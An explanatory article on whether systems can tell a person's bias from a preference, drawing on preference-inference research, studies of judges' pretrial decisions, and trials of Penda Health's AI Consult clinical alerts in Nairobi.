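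A written guideline can also catch mistakes, and a language model that has learned both the guideline and the usual practice can compare them. Hauskrecht and colleagues see their method as a complement to rules written by experts, and two examples support that view. A rule against antibiotics for bronchitis would catch the prescription that most of the private doctors write. It would not catch that a patient's levothyroxine had run out, but comparing the patient's care with usual practice would reveal this without anyone writing a rule for it.

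## Whether a model can tell a bias from a preference

A system that knows the guideline on antibiotics can detect that a doctor's order for a child with a cough departs from it, but can't tell why from the order alone. The doctor may wrongly believe that the cough is bacterial, or may know it is viral and want to reassure the child's mother. If the system mistakes a bias for a preference, it will help the doctor repeat the error, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it will keep objecting to something the doctor meant to do.

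### Why watching people is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide whatever produces a person's behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function, which scores every action in every situation by how well it fits what the person wants. The other is a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, false beliefs and biases:

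behaviour = planner(reward function)

An observer sees only a person's behaviour and has to infer both preferences and biases from it. If a doctor orders amoxicillin for every viral cough that sounds wet and no drug for any dry one, at least four explanations fit that pattern.

| What the doctor wants | How the doctor pursues it | What a helpful system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy children and no needless drugs | Sensibly, but in the false belief that wet coughs are bacterial | Flag the orders for amoxicillin |
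| Amoxicillin for wet coughs, nothing for dry ones | Perfectly | Leave the orders alone |
| The exact opposite | By always choosing the worst action | Reverse every order |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything, since no result is better than another |

All four doctors place the same orders. The records contain no evidence against even the implausible doctor who always chooses the worst action. A model could therefore predict every order correctly without determining whether any was a mistake.

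More records would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who already knows what the doctor would do in every possible situation, and even that observer could not tell a bias from a preference. If the doctor withholds amoxicillin after a laboratory test has ruled out bacteria, a colleague can conclude that the earlier orders came from a false belief only by assuming that the doctor wants the same thing before and after the test. A doctor who likes giving amoxicillin to untested children with wet coughs, and dislikes giving it to tested ones, would behave the same way.

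If the observer knows that a person is perfectly rational, watching them in enough different situations narrows down what they want. If the observer must allow for any kind of irrationality, every possible goal fits, because some way of choosing actions would always turn that goal into the observed behaviour. An AI that acts on a guess about the goal could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an existing theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some goal is at least half of the largest loss possible.

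### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that this measure doesn't favour the sensible explanation.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the doctor's orders has 1,000 lines. Explaining the orders as habit takes those 1,000 lines and one more to state that the doctor wants nothing. Explaining them as the choices of a doctor who gets exactly what they want takes the same 1,000 lines, a rule that gives a point to whatever action the program produces, and a rule that picks the action with the most points. Putting a minus sign in each of those two rules gives a third explanation, in which the doctor wants the opposite and always fails.

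The absurd explanations are never much longer than the sensible one, even if the shortest program is itself a simulation of a doctor with sensible goals and a false belief. Such a program could be short because a few goals and beliefs can generate thousands of orders, but the fixed habit could contain the same simulation with only a few extra lines. A doctor with the opposite goal and the opposite planner is always about as simple as the original, and confusing the two is the worst possible mistake for a system that acts on its conclusion.

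Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and these details can be intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer the claim about length as a conjecture, but the problem remains even if it is wrong. If the explanations are about equal in length, simplicity still gives no reason to prefer one over another.

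The proof also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. But to design it, they would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

### What a normative assumption adds

To tell a bias from a preference, a model has to assume something that observation alone could not establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, a belief about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, assuming that doctors want sick children to recover rules out a doctor who wants nothing or wants the opposite. It also makes the false belief about wet coughs a better explanation than a preference for amoxicillin.

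People constantly make such assumptions and often agree about them, which is why a colleague can spot the doctor's mistake. But they don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. So a developer who builds an assumption into a system partly decides what counts as a mistake.

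They also consider looking inside the person's decision process, using a hand of poker as an example. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he holds them. She matches his bet. If she wants money and is going by the odds, she expects to win, but if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and is going by his confidence, she expects to lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to match the bet.

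An observer who could read the steps of Alice's reasoning would see whether she was estimating the cards or studying Bob. But the observer would also need to know what each step stands for, which is difficult with a human brain. A doctor's written notes are a partial substitute. "Wet cough, likely bacterial" suggests a belief, while "mother very anxious" suggests a preference.

Many systems already contain a normative assumption that is not labeled as one. An example is the model of noisily rational choice, in which people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This model rules out absurd explanations of people's behavior, but it leads a system to treat a repeated mistake as a preference.

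A system can also create the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the product. Clinical software could do something similar if it pestered doctors until they stopped ordering amoxicillin, then treated the lack of orders as proof that they had never wanted to order it.

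### Modelling particular biases

One kind of assumption specifies which biases people may have. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a model that estimates a person's preferences together with two possible departures from rationality: false beliefs and giving in to temptation.

They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. A simple version is

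present value = reward ÷ (1 + delay in days)

By this formula, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth about 3.2 and the $110 about 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the $100 when the day comes.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer, so her route suggests that she preferred the café and failed to foresee the temptation, rather than that she wanted doughnuts from the start. Beth, who has similar tastes but knows her own weakness, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

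When several explanations fit a person's behavior, the model doesn't settle on one. Alice may not have known about the closer branch, or she may like the farther one better. If a noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

The researchers compared the model's conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker liked the café, then rated explanations for the two routes. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another, people wrote their own explanations without seeing that evidence, and the three most common kinds were the three that the model rated highest.

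The most relevant test showed someone choosing doughnuts twice and the café once. A model that allowed only for random error inferred a preference for doughnuts. A model that accounted for temptation gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants also thought so. This near-even split is weak evidence that people reason as the model does, but the example does show that someone's most frequent choice need not be what they prefer.

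Suppose a doctor resolves every morning to prescribe fewer antibiotics but gives in when a worried parent is in the room. A count of the doctor's orders would suggest a preference for antibiotics. But if the doctor also asks the clinic to remove amoxicillin from the quick-order menu, that request, like Beth's longer route, suggests that the orders are lapses.

Evans and colleagues used people's judgements as their standard because nobody knew what the imaginary walkers wanted, and they call for better standards. The model can also detect only the biases on its list. A developer would have to think of a false belief about wet coughs and add it as a separate entry. Later work extends the list. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for example, draws on research into how people with limited attention plan using a simplified picture of the world.

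### Learning the bias from data

Because nobody can list every bias, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried to learn the planner itself with a neural network. The paper illustrates the danger of assuming the wrong bias with a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works late for weeks and still misses the deadline. Software that attributed this to a weakness for immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

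Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers had to make assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the software knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

The tests used simulated people moving around small grids with rewards and penalties on certain squares. Some of these people were rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation, and half of them also made random errors. The software inferred what they wanted from their moves, then planned its own route. The table shows the average share of the highest possible reward that each version earned when all versions used the same kind of neural network.

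| What the software assumed | Share of the highest reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The person may have any bias, but some goals are known | 89.5% |
| The person may have any bias, but is close to rational | 86.4% |
| The person may have any bias, with no further help | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with one of the extra assumptions. The last row is what you would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The software in that row could predict the simulated people's moves on new grids at least as well as the other versions, but what it inferred about their goals was almost worthless.

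The neural network also planned imprecisely. When the simulated person was rational, software with an exact model of that person earned 98.1% of the highest possible reward, compared with about 87% for software with learned models. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Better planners would reduce the loss but not remove the need for the assumptions.

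The results for individual biases are more mixed than the averages suggest. An exact planner that wrongly assumed rationality still earned at least 96% with four of the five biases, provided the person made no random errors. The person usually still reached the best square, and the software needed only that information. With two of the people who did make random errors, the planner earned less than 9%. So a bias is not always a serious obstacle to learning what someone wants, but it is more of a problem when it changes where the person ends up, as a false belief about wet coughs does.

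The researchers acknowledge that the first assumption is also questionable outside a simulation. A doctor may be careful about drug doses and careless about coughs, so what the software learns from one kind of decision may not apply to the other.

### When a bias reveals what someone wants

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person can be easier to learn from than a rational one. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating one's control over events. They gave the software the correct model of each simulated person and measured how well it inferred that person's goals. For seven of the eight, all except loss aversion, some degree of irrationality made the inference better than it was with a rational person.

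Rational people with different goals may all do the same thing. In a driving simulation, each driver placed one of four levels of importance on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged safely between two other cars, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about how much they cared about speed. Those who planned three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but drove off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Watching the three-step planners gave the software about half of the information it needed to identify a driver's goal exactly.

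The same could happen in a clinic. Suppose every doctor puts the child's health first, but some also care about reassuring parents. Doctors who think ahead withhold antibiotics for viral coughs whether or not they care about reassurance, because they expect the drug's harm to outweigh any reassurance it gives. Doctors who think only about the current consultation prescribe the drug if they care about reassurance and withhold it if they don't, so only their decisions reveal the preference.

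Random error can be informative too. Under the noisily rational formula with a randomness of 1, someone picks the better of two options 88% of the time when it is better by 2, and about 60% of the time when it is better by 0.4. An observer can therefore use the error rate to estimate how much the person cares, but could learn only which option they prefer if they never erred.

This depends on having the right model of the person. Software that assumes the short-sighted doctors had considered the consequences would infer that they value reassurance above the child's health. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess about their goals. But in many cases, the software did much better once its model of the person included the right kind of bias, even if it misjudged how strong the bias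 was.

These results come from simulations, in which the researchers knew the true goals because they had chosen them. Chan and colleagues say they didn't use real people because checking an inference about someone's goals would require another way to find out those goals, and that method would rest on its own assumptions.

### What language models assume about people

Language models have no explicit planner, but researchers can test what the models assume about people. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests this in two ways, using models from 2024.

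The researchers first asked models to predict how people had chosen in nearly 10,000 problems involving gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. A rational person who cares only about the average payoff picks the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule but only about 0.61 with people's actual choices.

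In the other test, the models inferred preferences from choices. They read descriptions of 47 decisions in which someone chose one group of sweets over others, and judged how strongly each decision suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the decisions had a correlation of 0.97 with the human participants' ranking. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

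Psychologists have found that people also tend to treat others as rational when they interpret their choices, so that agreement shows only that the model matched people's assumptions about each other, which may be wrong. A system that reads behaviour this way will tend to take a biased choice as a sign of what the person wants, and fail to flag it. The test is only indirect evidence of this, because none of the 47 decisions contained a known bias. The participants who explained Alice's detour to the doughnut shop did allow for temptation, so people can recognise a bias when the situation is familiar, and language models might too.

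More recent tests have had broadly similar results. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models playing participants in business experiments reproduced some human biases but on average came closer to the best decision than people had. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering follow the axioms of rational choice more consistently than models that don't. They still differ from people in other ways. For example, they almost always avoid gambles with unknown odds.

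Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more like people's on tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. Such a model may be good at noticing a doctor's false belief, since it would be less likely to share it. But these studies mostly measure how models choose, not how well they explain someone else's choice.

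*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives a more direct example. ChatGPT-4o learned that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. They may just have wanted the larger number, but in every query the model concluded that they preferred the currency itself. The models in the study then favoured that currency in their own choices.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov's *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. According to the theory of human choice it was testing, people who see a purchase as a treat pay more attention to quality and less to price.

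Like people, every model chose the better product more often when it was a treat, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so. But in the ten models whose sensitivity to price and quality the researchers could measure, the two shifted as the theory predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type. Neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made the models behave more like people. A model can therefore make the same choice as a person for different reasons, so asking it what it would have chosen is a poor way to find out why a doctor placed an order.

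### Finding mistakes in real decisions

Economists face the same problem with real records. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) studied New York City judges, who must predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court when they decide on pretrial release. A judge who detains someone a statistical model rates as low-risk may have misjudged the risk, but may also have learned something in the courtroom or be stricter about certain crimes.

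Rambachan (2022), in an earlier draft of the paper, proves that detecting a mistake requires, among other things, assuming that some recorded facts affect only the judge's beliefs about risk and not the judge's values. For example, a judge may want to be more lenient with young defendants, but a record of missed court dates should matter only because it helps predict whether the defendant will miss another. If every fact could affect the judge's values, those values could explain almost any pattern of decisions.

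The other is a limit on what would have happened to the defendants the judge detained, since nobody can observe whether they would have appeared. Without such a limit, the judge might have had perfect private information about each of them.

The method also assumes that judges dislike both releasing people who then fail to appear and detaining people who would have appeared. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it rules out the judge who always tries to make the worst decision.

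### The misranking test

With these assumptions, a researcher can look for defendants whom the judge has put in the wrong order. Among defendants who are alike in everything that might affect the judge's values, such as race and age, the decisions make sense only if

highest failure rate in any group the judge released ≤ lowest upper limit on the failure rate in any group the judge detained

Suppose a judge released some young defendants with a high predicted risk, and 40% of them failed to appear. The judge also detained some young defendants of the same race with a low predicted risk, of whom at most 25% would have failed to appear. The judge could have detained some of the high-risk people and released the same number of low-risk people instead, which would have meant fewer failures to appear with the same number of people in jail. So no view about how bad detention is can justify both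 decisions.

Private information doesn't excuse the judge either. Whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom had already influenced who was released, so the 40% and 25% figures for those people reflect it.

The upper limit comes from comparing judges. Within a given courtroom and shift, New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge detains 3% of low-risk defendants, and another 9% of the group are released and fail to appear. If the whole group were released, at most 12% would fail to appear. Now suppose a strict judge detains 20% of a similar group, and another 7% of the group are released and fail to appear. Then at most 5% of the group are detained and would have failed to appear, which is a quarter of those the strict judge detained.

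Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, describe the results in more detail. They applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, a total of 243,118 cases. The share who failed it depends on which facts could affect the judges' values:

| Facts that may affect the judge's values | Judges who failed the test |
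|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These figures include a correction for testing many judges at once. Without it, the shares are between 48% and 56%. The published paper concludes that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, which means at least five of the 25 busiest judges, not a fifth of all judges in the city. The 20% is a minimum because the test catches only mistakes that no permitted set of values could explain. When the researchers counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as a bad outcome, at least 64% of the judges failed the test.

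The judges' worst mistakes all concerned defendants with a very high or very low predicted risk. They treated the safest defendants as riskier than they were and the riskiest as safer. Every judge passed the test for defendants in the middle of the range.

A judge could still fail the test because of a preference. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances that the records don't mention. If defendants with young children miss court more often, and a judge is reluctant to separate them from their children, the judge will knowingly release some people who are more likely to miss court. The test would count this as a mistake. New York also changed its bail rules considerably in 2019, so the results may not describe its judges today.

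### Replacing only the mistaken decisions

The test can also show which decisions software should take over. In the 2022 draft, Rambachan estimated what would happen if a statistical rule made some of these judges' decisions. The measure combined missed court dates with the number of people detained, and used the least favourable outcome the data allowed. When the rule replaced only decisions at the extremes of risk, where the judges made their mistakes, the result was never worse than the judges' own and up to 20% better. In the published version, Rambachan likewise concludes that where judges make systematic mistakes, replacing them with algorithms improves on the existing system.

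When the rule replaced all of a judge's decisions, the result depended on how much weight society gives to avoiding needless detention, and for some weights it was up to 25% worse. A likely reason is that judges have information about defendants in the middle of the range that the rule doesn't use, such as what the defendants said in court. Replacing the judges' decisions about these defendants loses that information without correcting any mistake the test could detect.

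This suggests that a system should flag only decisions at the extremes. Rambachan and Ludwig consider fully replacing judges only as a thought experiment about how useful advice could be if judges always followed it, which real judges would not.

### Testing for heart attacks

Doctors in emergency departments make a similar decision. Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied whether doctors order a stress test, which shows how the heart copes with exertion, for patients who may have had a heart attack. As Rambachan describes it, the records contain each patient's symptoms, history and demographic details, but they show whether a patient had a heart attack only for patients whose doctor ordered the test. Nobody knows how many untested patients had heart attacks, or how many detained defendants would have missed court.

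A doctor who misranks patients tests some who rarely turn out to have had a heart attack and doesn't test others who have had one more often. Neither excessive caution nor a wish to save money could explain both errors, because an overly cautious doctor would test both groups and a thrifty one would test the higher-risk patients first.

Studies of this kind usually assume that the doctor values every patient's diagnosis equally, so that patients' characteristics affect only the doctor's beliefs. This assumption is more plausible for some characteristics than for others. A doctor may avoid testing a very frail patient who could not withstand the treatment, and researchers who treat frailty only as a sign of risk would count this as a mistake. They could instead compare frail patients only with one another, which would account for doctors valuing a frail patient's diagnosis differently and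 still show where doctors misrank patients within each group.

The antibiotic orders are harder to test this way. A researcher could assume that a child's breathing rate affects only the doctor's beliefs about pneumonia, then compare children whose parents are equally worried and live equally far from the clinic. But clinics often don't record the breathing rate, and they rarely find out which coughs were bacterial. Without that information, it is hard to tell a doctor with a false belief from one who wants to reassure parents.

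### When a model can tell them apart

A model has a reasonable chance of telling a bias from a preference under the following conditions. These conditions can be combined, and each relies on some assumption about what people want or how they choose.

- The developer knows what kind of bias to look for. If doctors commonly believe that wet coughs are bacterial, the system can check whether a doctor's orders depend on how the cough sounds.
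- The system knows what the person wants in some similar decisions. In a training exercise where only the correct diagnosis counts, a doctor who calls every wet cough bacterial reveals a false belief, because there is no parent to reassure.
- The records include situations in which the bias and the preference lead to different choices, and it is fair to assume that the person wants the same thing throughout. After a test has ruled out bacteria, a misinformed doctor would stop prescribing the drug, while one who wants to reassure parents might continue.
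- Some recorded facts affect only the person's beliefs, and there is evidence of what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The misranking test needs both.
- The person can explain the choice, and the system asks.

Asking is often the easiest of these. If the clinic's software asks why the doctor wants amoxicillin, "it's a wet cough, so it's bacterial" is a claim the doctor can check against the guideline. "I know it's viral, but the mother is frightened" is a preference, and "they live a day's journey away" is information the software didn't have. A flag that asks for a reason can therefore both warn the doctor and help the system learn which kind of case this is.

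The answers are not always reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they often overlook their own biases. Some researchers doubt that people always have a settled preference to discover. A doctor short of time may also give whatever reason closes the message fastest. But even a brief answer can distinguish between explanations that years of prescribing records could not, and the doctor can give it before the child leaves the clinic.

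## Whether warnings improve decisions in clinics

In controlled trials, on-screen warnings and advice have usually improved clinicians' decisions, but not by much. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 122 such trials, covering about 1.2 million patients and more than 10,000 clinicians. All the trials predate today's language models.

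On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from 39% in the typical control group to about 45%. Prescribing improved by 4.4 points, vaccination by 5.9 and the ordering of tests by 6.8.

The results varied widely. Gains were 10 points or more in a quarter of the trials and 62 points in one. Systems that made clinicians acknowledge the advice and give a reason for not following it gained 4.8 points more than others, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 10. Systems that let clinicians carry out the recommended action from the message itself gained 4.4 points more. Gains were also much larger in trials in children's care. But when Kwan and colleagues adjusted for the strongest of these factors, the variation hardly shrank, and they concluded that finding a system that works is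 still largely trial and error.

Suggested reasons for the modest average include too many alerts. A warning may also address the wrong concern. A pop-up that lists the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic does little for a doctor whose main worry is that a very sick patient will get worse. That doctor may already know the guideline and order the drug because they prefer to guard against that risk, not because of a mistaken belief that the message could correct.

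### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built AI Consult to check the officers' work. Penda had earlier used reminders based on fixed rules. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to more than 90% within a year of the reminders' introduction, alongside other efforts to improve quality, but the rules covered only some common conditions.

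The first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, gave advice from a language model only when a clinician clicked a button during the visit and chose what to get feedback on. Penda's staff reviewed 100 of its answers, gave 85 one of the top two ratings and found none unsafe. Even so, clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the limited use to the need to ask for help and the interruption this caused. A more basic weakness of advice on request is that a clinician who wrongly believes a wet cough is bacterial has no reason to ask for it.

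The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit automatically. Clinicians type into separate boxes for the main complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Each time they finish one, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

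- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and the clinician sees a bell that they can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern, and a pop-up appears that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Clinicians can leave a decision unchanged after acknowledging a red alert, so AI Consult flags mistakes without correcting them.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult pointed out the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis so it could be treated. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. A specialist later confirmed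 that he had been born with a heart defect.

Much of Penda's work was deciding when the software should raise an alert. The developers first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so the developers moved the check earlier.

Penda's written instructions to the model set a threshold for each colour and gave examples of each. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or heart rate, triggered red alerts because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. Missing details in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. These requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed how clinicians worked too drastically, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. It also removed alerts about tests the clinics did not have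 and about children's blood pressure, which they do not routinely measure. Penda added the green tick after finding in testing that, without it, clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits. The software ran silently for clinicians without the tool, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received.

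At first the alerts made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

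A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month, the reductions had been only 6% and 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda was also fixing faults in the software that month, including slow responses, so the coaching may not explain all of the later improvement.

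These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. The relative and absolute figures together imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%, so about half of the treatment plans still contained an error that a reviewer considered meaningful.

The colours were informative but far from perfect. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so a green tick does not prove that a plan is sound.

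Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. Among visits with the tool, the share in which at least one part of the record got a red alert on its first check fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Without the tool, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Some of the drop may reflect clinicians learning to write what the software looks for, but a similar pattern appeared for treatments considered separately. Clinicians would not learn from a system that silently changed their orders, because they would not know they had made a mistake.

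The study has several weaknesses. The physicians judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

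### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Clinicians had no extra incentive to follow the advice, so the trial measured how the tool performs in ordinary use.

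The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Researchers called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used AI Consult.

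Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, their best estimate was that the tool reduced the odds of failure (the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not) by 23% (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase in the odds, or between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

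The family physicians reviewed 2,000 records. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan.

Antibiotics were an exception. Clinicians prescribed them to 76% of patients with a fever when using the tool and 79% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained to change, or that the 315 patients in this comparison were too few to show a change. Across all patients, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the language model cost 4 cents. The lower spending could be due to either fewer prescriptions or cheaper antibiotics.

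### How the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted result favoured it. A likely reason is that the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics rather than the effect of the tool.

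An invented example with two clinics illustrates the effect.

| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic. The combined failure rate is still higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it come from the clinic where treatment fails more often.

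The adjusted analysis largely compares patients within the same clinic, which removes this distortion. It also allows for differences between clinicians, so one busy clinician with many failures has less influence on the result. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic's effect were estimated separately, because the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another.

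The adjusted result is the better guide. NPR reported it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures and noted that it was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. A reader could easily miss that eight more patients had treatment failures in the group with the tool.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

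The reviewers considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians did not fully follow the advice in 805 cases. Even if all 284 justified responses were among those, the reviewers still considered 521 departures from the advice unjustified.

Clinicians fully complied with at most 21% of the sound flags. They may have complied at least partly with as many as 84%, but partial compliance can leave the more important problem unfixed, as when a clinician records a missing temperature but keeps a needless antibiotic.

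Advice can also be "safe and appropriate" without catching an important mistake. A suggestion to add a detail to the notes, for example, may be appropriate but make no difference to the patient. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that they are seldom wrong. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts about injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Another said the tool kept changing its recommended approach.

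### Why better decisions may not show in patients' health

Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could detect only a large effect. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Suppose that AI Consult really prevents 23% of failures. With about 4,650 patients in each group, the researchers would expect about 93 failures without the tool and 72 with it, a difference of 21. The typical size of a difference due to chance alone is

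√(1.5 × (93 + 72)) ≈ 16

where 1.5 is the trial's planned allowance for the fact that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. A difference normally has to be about twice this size to count as statistically significant. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Most errors also do not lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. Suppose the tool prevents 7 treatment errors in every 100 visits, as the 2025 study suggests, and that one such error in 50 (an invented figure) would have caused a failure. The tool would then prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits, when about 20 per 1,000 occur anyway. A substantial improvement in decisions can therefore barely change outcomes. The older systems had a similar pattern. In the 30 trials in Kwan and colleagues' analysis that reported outcomes such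 as blood pressure control or deaths, the median improvement was only 0.3 percentage points.

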